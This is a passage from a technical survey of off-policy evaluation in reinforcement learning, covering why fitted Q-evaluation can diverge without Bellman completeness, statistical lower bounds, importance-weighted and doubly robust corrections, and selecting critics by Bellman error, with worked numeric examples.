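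van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace the failure to a mismatch of norms. The Bellman operator shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, while regression picks the closest function in the root-mean-square norm under the data distribution. Neither step increases the error in its own norm, but each can increase it in the other's.

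If θ is too high by 1, the value errors are 1 and 2. Applying T^π makes both errors 1.98. This slightly reduces the largest error but raises the root-mean-square error on the logged data from 1.58 to 1.98. The regression must then fit a function whose second value is twice its first, and the closest such function has errors of 1.19 and 2.38. This lowers the root-mean-square error to 1.88 but raises the largest error above its original value of 2.

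The multiplier depends on how the log divides between the two states.

| Share of the log in the second state | Error multiplier per regression |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.485 |
| 50% | 1.188 |
| 90% | 1.017 |
| 96.1% | 1.000 |
| 99% (same as π's occupancy) | 0.992 |

FQE converges only if more than about 96% of the records come from the second state. If the function class were complete, the mix of records wouldn't affect convergence, because the regression could fit each Bellman update exactly and FQE would contract as the Bellman operator does.

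BRM succeeds on this example because the process is deterministic and θ = 1 is the only value with zero Bellman error. The example therefore shows a weakness of FQE, but it leaves open whether some better method could always succeed with a realizable class.

### Good features are not enough

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that even with a suitable function class and good data coverage, the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The paper assumes that the Q-function of every policy, not just π, is linear in d known features, and that the log covers all feature directions as evenly as possible at each of the H steps in an episode. For H = 1, least squares would succeed with a modest number of records. For longer episodes, any method needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ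 records to estimate a policy's return to within a constant.

The proof builds a process in which small values grow backward from the last step. Let m = d/2. Each step has m ordinary states and one special state. From any state, action 1 leads to the next step's special state, while action 2 leads from an ordinary state to its counterpart at the next step. The log contains both actions in every ordinary state but contains no special states.

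Each of the m ordinary states has its own feature vector for action 1, and the special state's feature vector is the sum of these m vectors divided by √m. Since values are linear in the features, if action 1 is worth v in every ordinary state, the special state is worth m × v/√m = √m × v. One step earlier, action 1 leads to that special state from everywhere, so action 1 is worth √m × v in every ordinary state, and the special state at that step is worth m × v. Over H steps, the value grows by a factor of m^(H/2).

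In the last step, the ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1 at random, with a mean of either 0 or m^(−H/2). All other logged rewards are 0. Episodes start in the special state, so the return under any policy is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. In the log, the two cases differ only in the mean of the last-step rewards. With d = 8 and H = 10, that mean is either 0 or 1/1,024, and telling these apart takes on the order of a million records. With H = 20, it takes about a trillion.

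FQE's errors grow in the same way. If the ordinary states share an overestimate, the special state multiplies it by √m and passes it back to all the ordinary states one step earlier. With linear regression, FQE is still unbiased here, but its variance is exponential in H.

Wang and colleagues also give two conditions that prevent this, completeness and a close match between the log and π's choices. Their bound on FQE's squared error contains a product of H factors, one per step, each measuring how much the features of π's next actions exceed what the log covers. Over 20 steps, the product is about 2.7 if every factor is 1.05 and about a million if every factor is 2.

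### Bounded density ratios are not enough either

Failure is possible even without the infinite density ratios that result when the special states are missing from the log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of a process in which the ratios are at most 16, there are two actions, and the function class contains only two functions, one of which is always correct.

From the start state, action 1 leads to a known reward, while action 2 leads to a random state from a hidden "planted" subset of the many intermediate states. A planted state leads either to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, or to Y, which gives no reward. No policy can reach the other intermediate states, but the log includes them. They lead to Y or to a state Z, whose reward never appears in the log. The analyst has to tell two cases apart.

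| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted share of the intermediate states | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that another intermediate state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged moves from intermediate states to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Return from taking action 2, at γ = 0.99 | 24.5 | 49.0 |

The overall frequencies are identical, so the analyst must learn which states are planted. That takes several records involving the same intermediate state, which are rare when there are many states. The paper proves that any method needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states. Multiplying the number of states by a million raises this bound only 100-fold, but S is practically unlimited when states are images or patient histories. The theorems concern learning a good policy, which here means deciding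 whether action 2 beats action 1. According to the paper, the construction extends to evaluation.

Unusually, the difficulty comes from data that π doesn't need, a problem the authors call over-coverage. If the log contained only reachable states, the share of moves to X would immediately give the answer. A second theorem shows that even with logs that real policies produced, the number of records must grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon.

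A class that is only realizable can still be enough in some settings. In deterministic processes, realizability and bounded density ratios are enough, because BRM's double-sampling problem disappears. The same paper also cites a 2021 algorithm by Xie and Jiang that assumes only realizability of the function class but needs stronger coverage from the data. This coverage condition requires that, for any state and action, no next state is more than C times as likely as it is in the log. The planted example violates the condition because intermediate states lead to Z and the log has no records from Z.

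### When the class only nearly contains Q^π

The function classes used in practice rarely contain Q^π exactly. With unlimited data, ordinary regression finds the function in the class closest to the truth, but a critic can be much further from Q^π than the best function in its class. Theorists call the ratio of the critic's error to the smallest error in the class the approximation factor.

The two-state process shows how large this factor can be. Raising the first state's reward from −0.98 to −0.88 makes the true values 1.1 and 2. Suppose also that 96% of the log comes from the second state. The best function in the class then has a root-mean-square error of 0.02 on this log. With unlimited data, LSTDQ, the linear form of BRM, gives θ = −4, so its estimated values are −4 and −8. Its root-mean-square error is 9.85, about 500 times the smallest possible.

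In *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) determine, up to constants, how small the approximation factor can be for linear classes under the best possible method. Their results cover several settings, including logs that cover all or only some of the states, and features that may or may not be identical for different states. Two problem-dependent quantities determine the factor when error is measured by the root-mean-square norm under the data, but only one does when it is measured by the largest error. Some amplification therefore comes from the problem itself, and neither more data nor a better algorithm will remove it.

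### Measuring the violation, or changing the weights

Realizability alone can't be enough, so any method that drops completeness must replace it with something else. Zanette keeps the usual algorithms and adds a factor to the bound that measures how badly the class and its Bellman images are misaligned. The other two factors, the size of the class and the coverage coefficient, are familiar. Older bounds for incomplete classes add the inherent Bellman error, which more data doesn't reduce. Zanette's bound has no such term, so with a realizable class the error can still shrink as data accumulate.

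The bound applies to the solutions of temporal-difference methods, including FQE, when those methods converge, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Misalignment can also magnify small errors in the data. In the original two-state process, with true values 1 and 2, the correct θ = 1 solves LSTDQ's equation on the 96% log. But solving for θ means dividing by 0.0008, so if the rewards are noisy, an error of 0.001 in the logged averages moves θ by 1.25.

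van der Laan and Kallus remove the cause of the divergence by changing the regression. They weight each record by an estimated density ratio, so that the regression measures distance under π's own visits instead of under the log. The targets stay the same, and the analyst estimates the weights once and reuses them in every round. The visits they use start from the logged states and have a discount factor β of their own, which may be anything between γ² and 1. With exact weights and a convex class, each round shrinks the root-mean-square distance to FQE's limit by at least a factor of γ/√β.

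The natural choice β = γ gives a factor of √γ, or about 0.995 at γ = 0.99. In the two-state process with the evenly split log, the actual multiplier falls from 1.188 to 0.991. If the class doesn't contain Q^π, the limit's error is at most 1/(1−√γ) times the smallest error in the class, or about 200 times at γ = 0.99. A larger β lowers that multiple towards 100 but usually makes the weights more variable.

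In practice the weights also contain errors. The finite-sample bound multiplies the weights' error by how far the Bellman images lie outside the function class. If the class is complete, this distance is zero and the accuracy of the weights doesn't matter. If the class is realizable, meaning it contains Q^π, their accuracy matters less near the solution. The critic converges to Q^π without completeness if one class contains Q^π, another contains the density ratio, and the logged data cover the states and actions that π visits.

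Weighted FQE requires estimating the weights, which may be as hard as estimating the Q-function. The theory doesn't cover standard neural networks, because they don't form a convex class, and it assumes separate data for estimating the weights. In small processes where van der Laan and Kallus could compute the weights exactly, weighted FQE stayed stable where ordinary FQE slowed down or diverged. With learned weights, the benefit was modest. On 50 simulated logs of a pole-balancing task, each with 25,000 transitions, weighting reduced the average error in the policy's value from 6.00 to 5.15 and helped in 44 logs. This was not a severe test of either method, because the behaviour policy gave every action some probability and the weights were mild enough to leave an effective sample size of about three-quarters of the log.

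### Keeping whole episodes together

The planted-state construction samples each transition separately, from different episodes. The data therefore seldom includes both a transition from action 2 into a particular state and a transition out of that same state. A log of whole episodes would record both transitions together.

*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk and Weisz, 2024) proves that data from complete episodes can remove the barrier when the goal is to learn a policy. The proof assumes that every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features and that density ratios are bounded for all policies. The number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best return is then polynomial in d, the horizon H and the coverage coefficient, divided by ε², and does not depend on the number of states. The proof approximates the process by a simpler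 one that skips certain states and has linear transitions. Complete episodes make it easy to estimate what happens between the remaining states, which is still difficult with separate transitions.

*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) studies evaluating an arbitrary policy under similar assumptions, with independent episodes from one behaviour policy. Whole episodes are often available because most logs already record them. The other conditions are demanding for evaluating a single policy, because the features must represent the Q-functions of all policies and the log must cover every state-action pair that any policy could reach.

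### A bound that the analyst can compute

Q-MMR, the method in Li and Jiang's paper, assumes only that the class contains Q^π and that the log consists of n independent episodes of H steps. It gives every record a weight and estimates the return as the weighted sum of logged rewards, averaged over episodes. It chooses the weights one step at a time, from the start of the episode to the end, so that for every function f in the class

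average of w_h f(s_h, a_h) ≈ average of w_{h−1} f(s_h, π), with w₀ = 1.

The left side uses the logged actions, while the right side uses the actions π would take in the states at step h, with each episode given its weight from the previous step. If several sets of weights match equally well, Q-MMR uses the set with the smallest mean square.

The error bound follows from another telescoping argument. Replace each reward by the drop in Q^π from one step to the next, which is correct on average, then use the matching condition to cancel successive terms. With probability at least 1 − δ,

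|estimate − J(π)| ≤ Σ_h (matching error at step h) + V_max √( 2 ln(2(H+1)/δ) / n ) × Σ_h ‖w_h‖,

where V_max is the largest possible total reward and ‖w_h‖ the root-mean-square weight at step h. The size of the function class doesn't appear, because the argument needs the random errors to average out for only one function, Q^π. And since the matching errors and weights are both visible to the analyst, the bound can be computed from the log.

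This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because the weights can become large. In Wang and colleagues' construction they grow by a factor of √m per step, and the computed bound grows with them. With linear features, Q-MMR gives the same estimate as linear FQE, so it can also diverge exponentially where FQE does. Li and Jiang show that completeness prevents this instability, although the weights can still be large if coverage is poor. Without completeness, an analyst can tell from a wide bound when the data and the function class can't support an estimate.

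The bound can be wide even in easy cases. Suppose the log comes from π, π is deterministic, and each of 10 steps gives a reward between 0 and 1. Weights of 1 then match exactly. With 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.8 on a return that can't exceed 10. Averaging the logged returns and applying the classifier-style guarantee gives a bound of 0.14. Most of the difference comes from adding up a separate error allowance for each step.

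Q-MMR also needs a fixed horizon and independent episodes. The proof fails if earlier outcomes influenced how later episodes were collected. Li and Jiang expect similar difficulties with the discounted, never-ending tasks for which people often use FQE.

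## Can importance weights correct the critic's error?

Importance weights can remove a critic's bias completely if the analyst knows how likely the behaviour policy was to take each logged action. However, they add noise to the estimate, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Learned density ratios can avoid that growth, but they also contain errors, and the remaining bias depends on the product of the ratios' error and the critic's Bellman error.

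### Weighting whole episodes

Importance sampling needs no critic. It multiplies each logged episode's total reward by how much more likely π was than the behaviour policy π_b to produce that episode, and averages the results. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves a product of action-probability ratios:

ρₜ = [π(a₀|s₀)/π_b(a₀|s₀)] × … × [π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_b(aₜ|sₜ)].

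The weight of an H-step episode is the value of ρ at its last step. The average is unbiased as long as π_b could take any action that π might take.

If no single ratio exceeds C_A, the weight can reach C_A to the power H, and Jiang and Xie bound the error by a constant times

V_max × √( C_Aᴴ ln(1/δ) / n ),

where V_max is the largest possible return and n the number of episodes. If C_A is at most 1 + 1/H, the power stays below 2.72 for any H. But then π has to be very close to the policy that produced the log.

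The earlier one-state process, in which π_b picks between two actions at random and π always takes the same one, is a less favourable case. Suppose π's action earns 1 per step, without discounting. An episode that follows π throughout has weight 2ᴴ, and every other episode has weight 0. With H = 10, about ten episodes in a log of 10,000 follow π throughout. With H = 20, the expected number is 0.01, so the estimate is zero in 99 logs out of 100, although the true return is 20. In the remaining log, a single matching episode produces an estimate of about 2,100.

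Weighting each reward only by the ratios up to its own step reduces the noise, because later actions can't affect an earlier reward. Another variant, weighted importance sampling, divides the estimate by the average weight, which introduces a bias that disappears as the log grows. With a single episode, the weight cancels out, so the method estimates the return of π_b instead of π.

### Correcting the critic's prediction

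The telescoping identity suggests a better use for these weights. The critic's error is made up of Bellman errors along π's path, and the weights make averages over the logged data behave as if the data came from that path. An analyst can therefore use the weights to estimate the critic's error and subtract it from the critic's estimate.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, developed this estimator for sequential decisions, extending an earlier one for single decisions. They define it recursively. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as one sum:

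estimate = average of f(s₀,π) + average over episodes of Σₜ γᵗ ρₜ [ rₜ + γf(sₜ₊₁,π) − f(sₜ,aₜ) ].

The first term is the critic's own estimate. Each bracket is a one-step prediction error, whose average at a given state-action pair is the negative of the Bellman error there. The sum of the brackets, weighted by ρₜ, has average −(J_f(π) − J(π)), which exactly cancels the critic's error.

This works for any critic, however bad, because the ratios come from known probabilities and not from a fitted function. In a given state, the ratio times f(s,a), averaged over the logged actions, equals f(s,π). Whatever the critic adds to the estimate in one place, it therefore takes away elsewhere on average. In a single log the two amounts don't match exactly, which is why the critic still affects the variance. Jiang and Li's variance formula contains the critic only through terms of the form

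γ²ᵗ × E[ ρₜ₋₁² × variance of (ratio at step t × value error) over the logged actions ].

A smaller value error usually means less noise. If f is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to step-by-step importance sampling.

The table applies this to the one-state example with 10,000 episodes and a critic that is 10% too high at every step. The entries are root-mean-square errors, except the one for the uncorrected critic, whose error is fixed.

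| Steps H (also the true return) | Whole-episode weights | Step-by-step weights | Critic alone | Critic with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 205 | 25 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

At 10 steps, the correction removes over 90% of the critic's error. At 20 steps, it increases the root-mean-square error, mainly because in rare logs one episode happens to follow π to the end, and that episode alone lowers the estimate by 21.

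In practice, the critic must be fitted on different episodes from those used to correct it. Otherwise it may have fitted the noise in those episodes, and its prediction errors there will look smaller than they are. Jiang and Li split the log in two, correct each half with a critic fitted on the other half, and average the results, which uses every episode. The action probabilities must also be right. The term "doubly robust" originally refers to the case where the analyst estimates these probabilities. The estimator is then unbiased in large samples if either the probabilities or the critic's function class is correctly specified, but it can be biased if both are wrong.

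### When the correction adds noise

The correction can add noise even when the critic is perfect. If rewards or transitions are random, the one-step prediction errors are zero only on average, and the weights magnify the individual errors. Suppose π's action in the 20-step example earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A perfect critic gives the true return of 10, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of 7.2, even with 10,000 episodes.

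Jiang and Li prove that some of this noise is unavoidable if the analyst assumes nothing about how histories are related. When each state is the complete history so far, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect critic. They see a case for making so few assumptions, since each assumption makes an evaluation's result less credible. But in the one-state example, the analyst knows that all histories lead to the same state, and an estimator that uses this can have a much lower variance.

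Thomas and Brunskill built two small test problems, one where the correction helps and one where it hurts. In the first, the learned model used to compute the critic converges to the wrong process, so the uncorrected estimate stops improving as the log grows, while the corrected one keeps converging to the policy's true performance. In the second, the model quickly becomes accurate, and the uncorrected estimate has the lower error because the correction adds little but noise. Their correction used normalized weights and was the most accurate of the weighted estimators throughout.

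They therefore correct only part of each episode. For several values of j, they apply importance-weighted corrections to the first j steps and use the model for the rest, then mix these estimates to minimize estimated variance plus squared bias. The bias is hard to estimate because the true return is unknown, so they approximate it by the distance from each partial estimate to a confidence interval around the fully corrected one. With few episodes that interval is wide, so the estimated bias is small and the mixture relies on the model. In most tests the mixture was about as accurate as the better of full correction and the model alone, and it beat both on a problem where the model was wrong only early in each episode.

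Jiang and Li's experiments show a similar pattern. On Mountain Car, a 100-step simulated driving task with deterministic transitions, the corrected critic beat importance sampling for all four target policies tested. Using a constant guess instead of a fitted critic usually helped too. But Thomas and Brunskill point out that an uncorrected model did better than the doubly robust estimator in some of these results. On a sailing task with random transitions, the corrected estimate clearly beat the uncorrected one when π was three-quarters identical to the random behaviour policy, where the weights are least extreme.

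### Weights for state-action pairs

The exponential growth comes from weighting sequences of actions. The density ratio w = d^π/d^D gives each state-action pair a single weight, regardless of how the process reached it. In the one-state example, w is 2 for π's action and 0 for the other at any horizon. For 20 steps, we can estimate π's total reward by multiplying each logged reward by w, averaging over all records and multiplying by 20. This estimate has a standard error of 0.045, compared with 25 for step-by-step weights.

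The analyst doesn't know w, because it depends on where π would go. Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018 to learn the ratio for states and multiply it by the known action ratio. Uehara, Huang and Jiang, in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, learn the ratio for state-action pairs directly, which makes the behaviour policy's probabilities unnecessary. Their method uses the fact that a draw from π's occupancy is either a start pair or the successor of another draw. For the correct w and every function g,

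E_{d^D}[ w(s,a) (g(s,a) − γg(s′,π)) ] = (1−γ) × (average of g(s,π) over start states).

Everything here except w is either known or can be estimated by averaging over the logged data. The method chooses w from a class W to minimize the largest violation over a second class of test functions g.

For the machine, two test functions are enough. The first sets g to 1 for a working machine and 0 for a broken one. In the log with 5% broken machines, the equation becomes 0.95 × w(working) × (1 − 0.81) = 0.1, so w(working) = 0.55. The second swaps the two values of g and gives w(broken) = 9.47. These are the ratios found earlier from the occupancy, but this calculation doesn't require knowing how often π visits each state.

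The roles can also be reversed, using weight functions to learn the critic. This method chooses a critic f whose Bellman error averages to zero under every weight function in a class. It avoids the double-sampling problem because it never squares the Bellman error, and it doesn't need Bellman completeness. With enough data, it estimates the return accurately if the critic class contains Q^π and the weight class contains w. Huang and Jiang noted in 2022 that no other family of methods was known to estimate returns from a reasonable amount of logged data under assumptions this weak.

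### What remains after the correction

A learned ratio ŵ can take the place of the episode weights in the doubly robust estimator. Uehara and colleagues credit this combination to Kallus and Uehara, whose approach is called double reinforcement learning. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) describes an estimator of the same kind. The corrected estimate is

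J_f(π) + (1/(1−γ)) × E_{d^D}[ ŵ(s,a) (r + γf(s′,π) − f(s,a)) ].

With unlimited data, the second term equals −(1/(1−γ)) × E_{d^D}[ŵ b], where b is the Bellman error. If the log covers every pair π visits, the telescoping identity gives the critic's own error as (1/(1−γ)) × E_{d^D}[w b]. Adding the two leaves

remaining error = (1/(1−γ)) × E_{d^D}[ (w − ŵ) b ].

Uehara and colleagues state a formula of this form for the return multiplied by 1−γ. (Their printed version has the opposite sign, as one can check by setting the weights to zero.) The error vanishes if the weights are exact or if the critic satisfies the Bellman equation. If both are slightly wrong, it is at most

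(1/(1−γ)) × (root-mean-square error of ŵ) × (root-mean-square Bellman error),

with both averages taken over the log. Making each factor ten times smaller makes this bound a hundred times smaller.

In the machine example, the effect of errors in the weights depends heavily on where they occur. All rows use the log with 5% broken machines and a root-mean-square Bellman error of 0.1.

| Learned weights | ŵ, working | ŵ, broken | Worst error in the return |
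|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0 | 2.19 |
| 20% too low everywhere | 0.44 | 7.58 | 0.44 |
| Half the true weight on broken machines, average 1 | 0.80 | 4.74 | 1.09 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1.94 |
| All the weight on broken machines, average 1 | 0 | 20 | 2.41 |

The 20% case understates the harm that wrong weights can do. True density ratios always average 1 over the log, so an analyst could find and remove a uniform error by rescaling. A wrong weight on the rare state is more likely and does more damage. With the correction, the most harmful Bellman error is proportional to w − ŵ instead of w, so it is largest where the weights are most wrong.

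If a critic is too high by a constant, its Bellman error is the same everywhere, so any weights that average 1, even equal weights, completely remove the effect of the shift. This is useful because a constant shift is the worst case when only the largest Bellman error is known.

The formula holds for an unlimited log. With n independent records, the correction also has sampling noise. For the machine, with a perfect critic and perfect weights, its standard error is 7.7/√n, or 0.24 for 1,000 records and 0.08 for 10,000. So with 1,000 records, correcting a critic whose estimate is off by 0.1 usually makes the estimate worse. The noise is this low only because broken machines always earn 0. If their rewards averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the large weight on them would raise the standard error at 1,000 records from 0.24 to 0.71.

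### How much double protection there is

An estimate that combines the critic with importance weights is accurate if either one is. These are nearly two independent chances of being right when the action probabilities are known, because the weights are then correct by design. Learned weights come from the same log as the critic, and often from the same features, so both can be wrong at once.

Importance weights most clearly fail to correct the critic's error when the log lacks the relevant data. In the earlier example, where the log covers only last year's machines and π will run this year's less reliable ones, the critic's estimate is too high by 1.69. Its Bellman error on the log is zero, so the correction is zero for any weights. The density ratio w doesn't exist here, because it requires the log to cover π and π visits only unlogged states. Q^π exists whatever the log contains, as Jiang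 and Xie note. Analysts can learn a clipped version of the ratio instead, but clipping cannot supply the missing observations.

Even when coverage is good, the correction can be zero if the weights and the critic share features. Uehara and colleagues show that when both are linear in the same features, the two methods give the same estimate of the return, and the critic is the LSTDQ solution. This critic's Bellman error is uncorrelated with every feature, and therefore with any linear combination of them, including the weights, so the correction is exactly zero.

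Using the wrong weights can make the estimate worse, as the misspecified two-state process from the previous section shows. The second state makes up 96% of the log. LSTDQ estimated the first state's value as −4 instead of 1.1, so if episodes start there, the estimated return is too low by 5.1. The true density ratios are 0.25 for the first state and 1.03 for the second, and with those weights the correction removes the whole error. Weights proportional to the critic's single feature leave the estimate at −4. Equal weights move it to −13.6 because they give the first state too much weight. The critic's Bellman error is large and positive in that state and small and negative in the second, so the extra weight reverses the sign of the correction.

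The weights don't always have to match the density ratio. By the same algebra as before, it is enough for ŵ to satisfy the weight equation for a single function, the critic's value error f − Q^π, and the corrected estimate is then exact. Uehara and colleagues give an extreme example with no critic, where the weights are tested only against Q^π and a constant weight gives the right return. For the machine, this constant is 0.55, which is the true average reward under π (0.526) divided by the average logged reward (0.95).

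Jiang and Xie give a more practical version. If the Bellman error is linear in known features φ, the weights only have to reproduce π's mean feature. One solution is

ŵ(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄,

where Σ is the data average of φφᵀ and φ̄ is the mean feature under π. The mean square of these weights is φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄, the coverage coefficient for linear classes. They can exist even when the density ratio is infinite, though they then rely on the assumption that similar features mean similar behaviour.

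Density ratios also require the recorded state to include everything that affects what happens next. If a hospital record omits something about the patient that affects later outcomes, the analyst can treat the whole history as the state. Each history then needs its own weight, which is the product of action ratios from importance sampling, so the exponential growth returns.

Experiments haven't yet shown how often learned weights correct a poor critic's error. Learning the weights means minimizing over one function class while maximizing over another. This is manageable when the test functions come from a kernel class, where the maximum has a closed form, but difficult when both classes are neural networks. Jiang and Xie give that difficulty as one reason few people use these methods. In Uehara and colleagues' experiment on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, the critic learned with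 weights as test functions appeared to be the most accurate of the four methods compared. All four used a learned critic or learned weights alone, so the experiment didn't test the doubly robust combination.

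## Can the logged data show how large the critic's error is?

Logged data can show that a critic contradicts the recorded outcomes, but showing how far its estimated return is from the true return requires assumptions about the function class, the data's coverage or how the data were collected. Analysts can't compute the value error directly because the log doesn't contain Q^π. They instead measure the Bellman error, compare several critics, or report an interval rather than a single number.

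### Low Bellman error, wrong value

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how good a proxy the Bellman error on logged data is for the value error, using five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The target policy was a fully trained expert that takes one fixed action in each state. The behaviour policy was the same expert with noise. At noise level 0.5, for example, it took a random action with probability 0.5 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to its actions, which range from −1 to 1.

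The researchers trained critics by BRM and FQE on each log, then measured the Bellman error and the value error on separate test data. To find the true values, they ran the target policy in the simulator. The simulator and the policy are deterministic, so the researchers could compute the Bellman error exactly, and double sampling can't explain the results. The table shows the mean squared Bellman error and the average absolute error in value, as a fraction of the average true value, at noise level 0.5.

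| Simulated robot | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

Anyone who chose between these critics by their Bellman error would have picked the worse one in all 25 combinations of robot and noise level. As the noise on HalfCheetah rose from 0.1 to 0.5, BRM's Bellman error fell from 2.02 to 0.09 while its value error rose from 0.36 to 0.50.

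The Bellman error did not reliably rank the accuracy of even those critics trained by the same method. For BRM, it correlated strongly with the critic's error on test data from the target policy (0.74 to 0.99). On test data with noise level 0.1, the correlations were negative for all five robots, from −0.46 to −0.83, so the BRM critics with smaller Bellman errors tended to be less accurate. For FQE, the correlations ranged from −0.90 to 0.85, and FQE's training loss predicted accuracy no better.

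Because of the Gaussian noise, the logged actions differ from the ones π would take. The next-step prediction f(s′,π) is therefore always for an action missing from the log, and BRM can set it to whatever value makes the logged predictions consistent. BRM's estimates were typically closer to the behaviour policy's value than to the target policy's. On the noisiest logs, it gave the same value to the expert as to a policy with a tenth of the training.

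FQE can't adjust the next-step prediction in this way. Fujimoto and colleagues show that one exact FQE update reduces the largest value error on the logged pairs if that error is larger than γ times the largest expected error at the next step. FQE therefore works when the critic generalizes well from the logged actions to π's actions, but we can't confirm from the log that it does.

### When Bellman errors select well

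Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They evaluated candidate estimates of the best policy's Q-function in tasks with a fixed list of actions. For each candidate, they ran a separate regression to predict the reward plus the discounted next value. The mean squared difference between the candidate and this prediction on held-out records estimates the squared Bellman error. The regression is ordinary supervised learning, so the analyst can tune it on held-out data, which isn't possible for the critic itself.

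Their guarantee assumes that every state-action pair has a probability of at least ψ in the data. If a candidate's estimated root-mean-square Bellman error is at most ε, and that estimate is itself off by at most δ, then

root-mean-square value error ≤ (ε + δ) / (√ψ (1−γ)).

At γ = 0.99 and ψ = 0.001, the multiplier is about 3,200. The bound is therefore useful only if the analyst can estimate Bellman errors accurately, the data cover everything reasonably well, and at least one candidate has a very small Bellman error.

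A test with four states and 30 candidates shows why the last condition matters. Among the candidates with high Bellman errors, the one with the lowest error produced a policy with a return of 0.185, while the best policy in that group had a return of 0.953. Once the researchers included candidates with low Bellman errors, the top selections were all close to optimal.

On four Atari games, selecting policies with the method also gave better policies than selecting them by squared one-step prediction error. Running it took almost a week per log on six A100 GPUs.

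The two papers' results are compatible. Fujimoto and colleagues' robots fully meet the first of these conditions, but the noisy logs fail the second because they never contain π's own actions. BRM also trains critics to have a low Bellman error on the log, so a low error there is weak evidence that a critic is accurate. Most of Zitovsky and colleagues' candidates came from methods that don't minimize this error directly.

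Bellman error can be a poor guide to value error even when the data cover the target policy well. Fujimoto and colleagues found that critics trained by Bellman residual minimization (BRM) often had the lowest Bellman error and the highest value error, even on a million transitions from the target policy. With good coverage, a small enough Bellman error rules out a large value error. But if two critics have moderate Bellman errors, the one with the smaller Bellman error may have the larger value error.

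The Atari results also concern the returns of the selected policies, not how accurately those returns were estimated. Zitovsky and colleagues expect Bellman errors to track FQE's accuracy more closely than they track policy performance, but they leave the combination with FQE to future work.

### When one of two critics is correct

The critic that FQE produces depends on the network, the learning rate and the length of training, so an analyst usually has to choose among several critics. Choosing correctly is hard even when there are only two and one of them is exactly Q^π.

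Suppose the two critics for the machine are the true Q-function and the flat critic from earlier, which gives working and broken machines almost the same value. As we saw, the squared one-step prediction error is lower for the flat critic, however long the log is. Estimating the Bellman errors by regression would avoid this problem, but it requires a function class that contains the flat critic's Bellman image. Knowing that one of the two critics is correct doesn't give us such a class.

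Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, solve this by using the two critics themselves as features. Q^π is then a linear function of the features, with coefficients (1, 0) or (0, 1), and LSTDQ can find it without completeness. For each candidate Q_i, the method reduces to computing

loss(Q_i) = max over k of | average of Q_k(s,a) × (Q_i(s,a) − r − γQ_i(s′,π)) |.

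The prediction error isn't squared, so double sampling isn't a problem. With more than two candidates, k runs over all of them, and the method, LSTD-Tournament, selects the one with the smallest loss.

Suppose the log is unlimited and 5% of its records show a broken machine. With the true Q-function as Q_k, the true Q-function has a loss of 0 and the flat critic has a loss of 0.24. With the flat critic's own values as Q_k, the flat critic's loss would be only 0.006, and the problem would not show up.

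With a finite log, the tournament can still reject the correct critic. That critic's prediction is off by 4.3 whenever a machine breaks, because it gives breakdowns little weight, while the flat critic's prediction errors on working machines are close to zero. Sampling noise therefore affects almost only the correct critic. The tournament picks the flat critic in about 55% of logs with 1,000 records and about 6% of logs with 10,000.

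The method's guarantee is much more pessimistic. For m candidates that include Q^π, the error in the return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(24 V_max³ / σ) × √( ln(8m/δ) / n ),

where V_max is the largest possible return and σ is the smallest singular value of LSTDQ's matrix over the pairs that include Q^π. For the machine's two critics, σ is 0.15. Bringing the bound down to an error of 1 with 95% confidence would take about 150 billion records.

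The bound also deteriorates when two candidates are nearly identical, as can happen when they differ only slightly in their training settings. van der Laan and colleagues avoid this by testing each candidate against its differences from the others. The ideal test for a candidate Q_i would be its own value error, Δ = Q_i − Q^π, because

average of Δ × (Bellman error of Q_i) = average of Δ × (Δ − γ × expected Δ at the next step).

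If the right side is at least some positive κ times the average of Δ², a small left side guarantees a small value error. The analyst doesn't know Δ, but Q_i − Q_j is close to it whenever Q_j is close to Q^π. For each j, the method subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of Q_i − Q_j, so that a bad comparator doesn't disqualify a good candidate. It then takes the worst result over all j. On 1,000 machine records, it would choose the flat critic in about 21% of logs instead of 55%.

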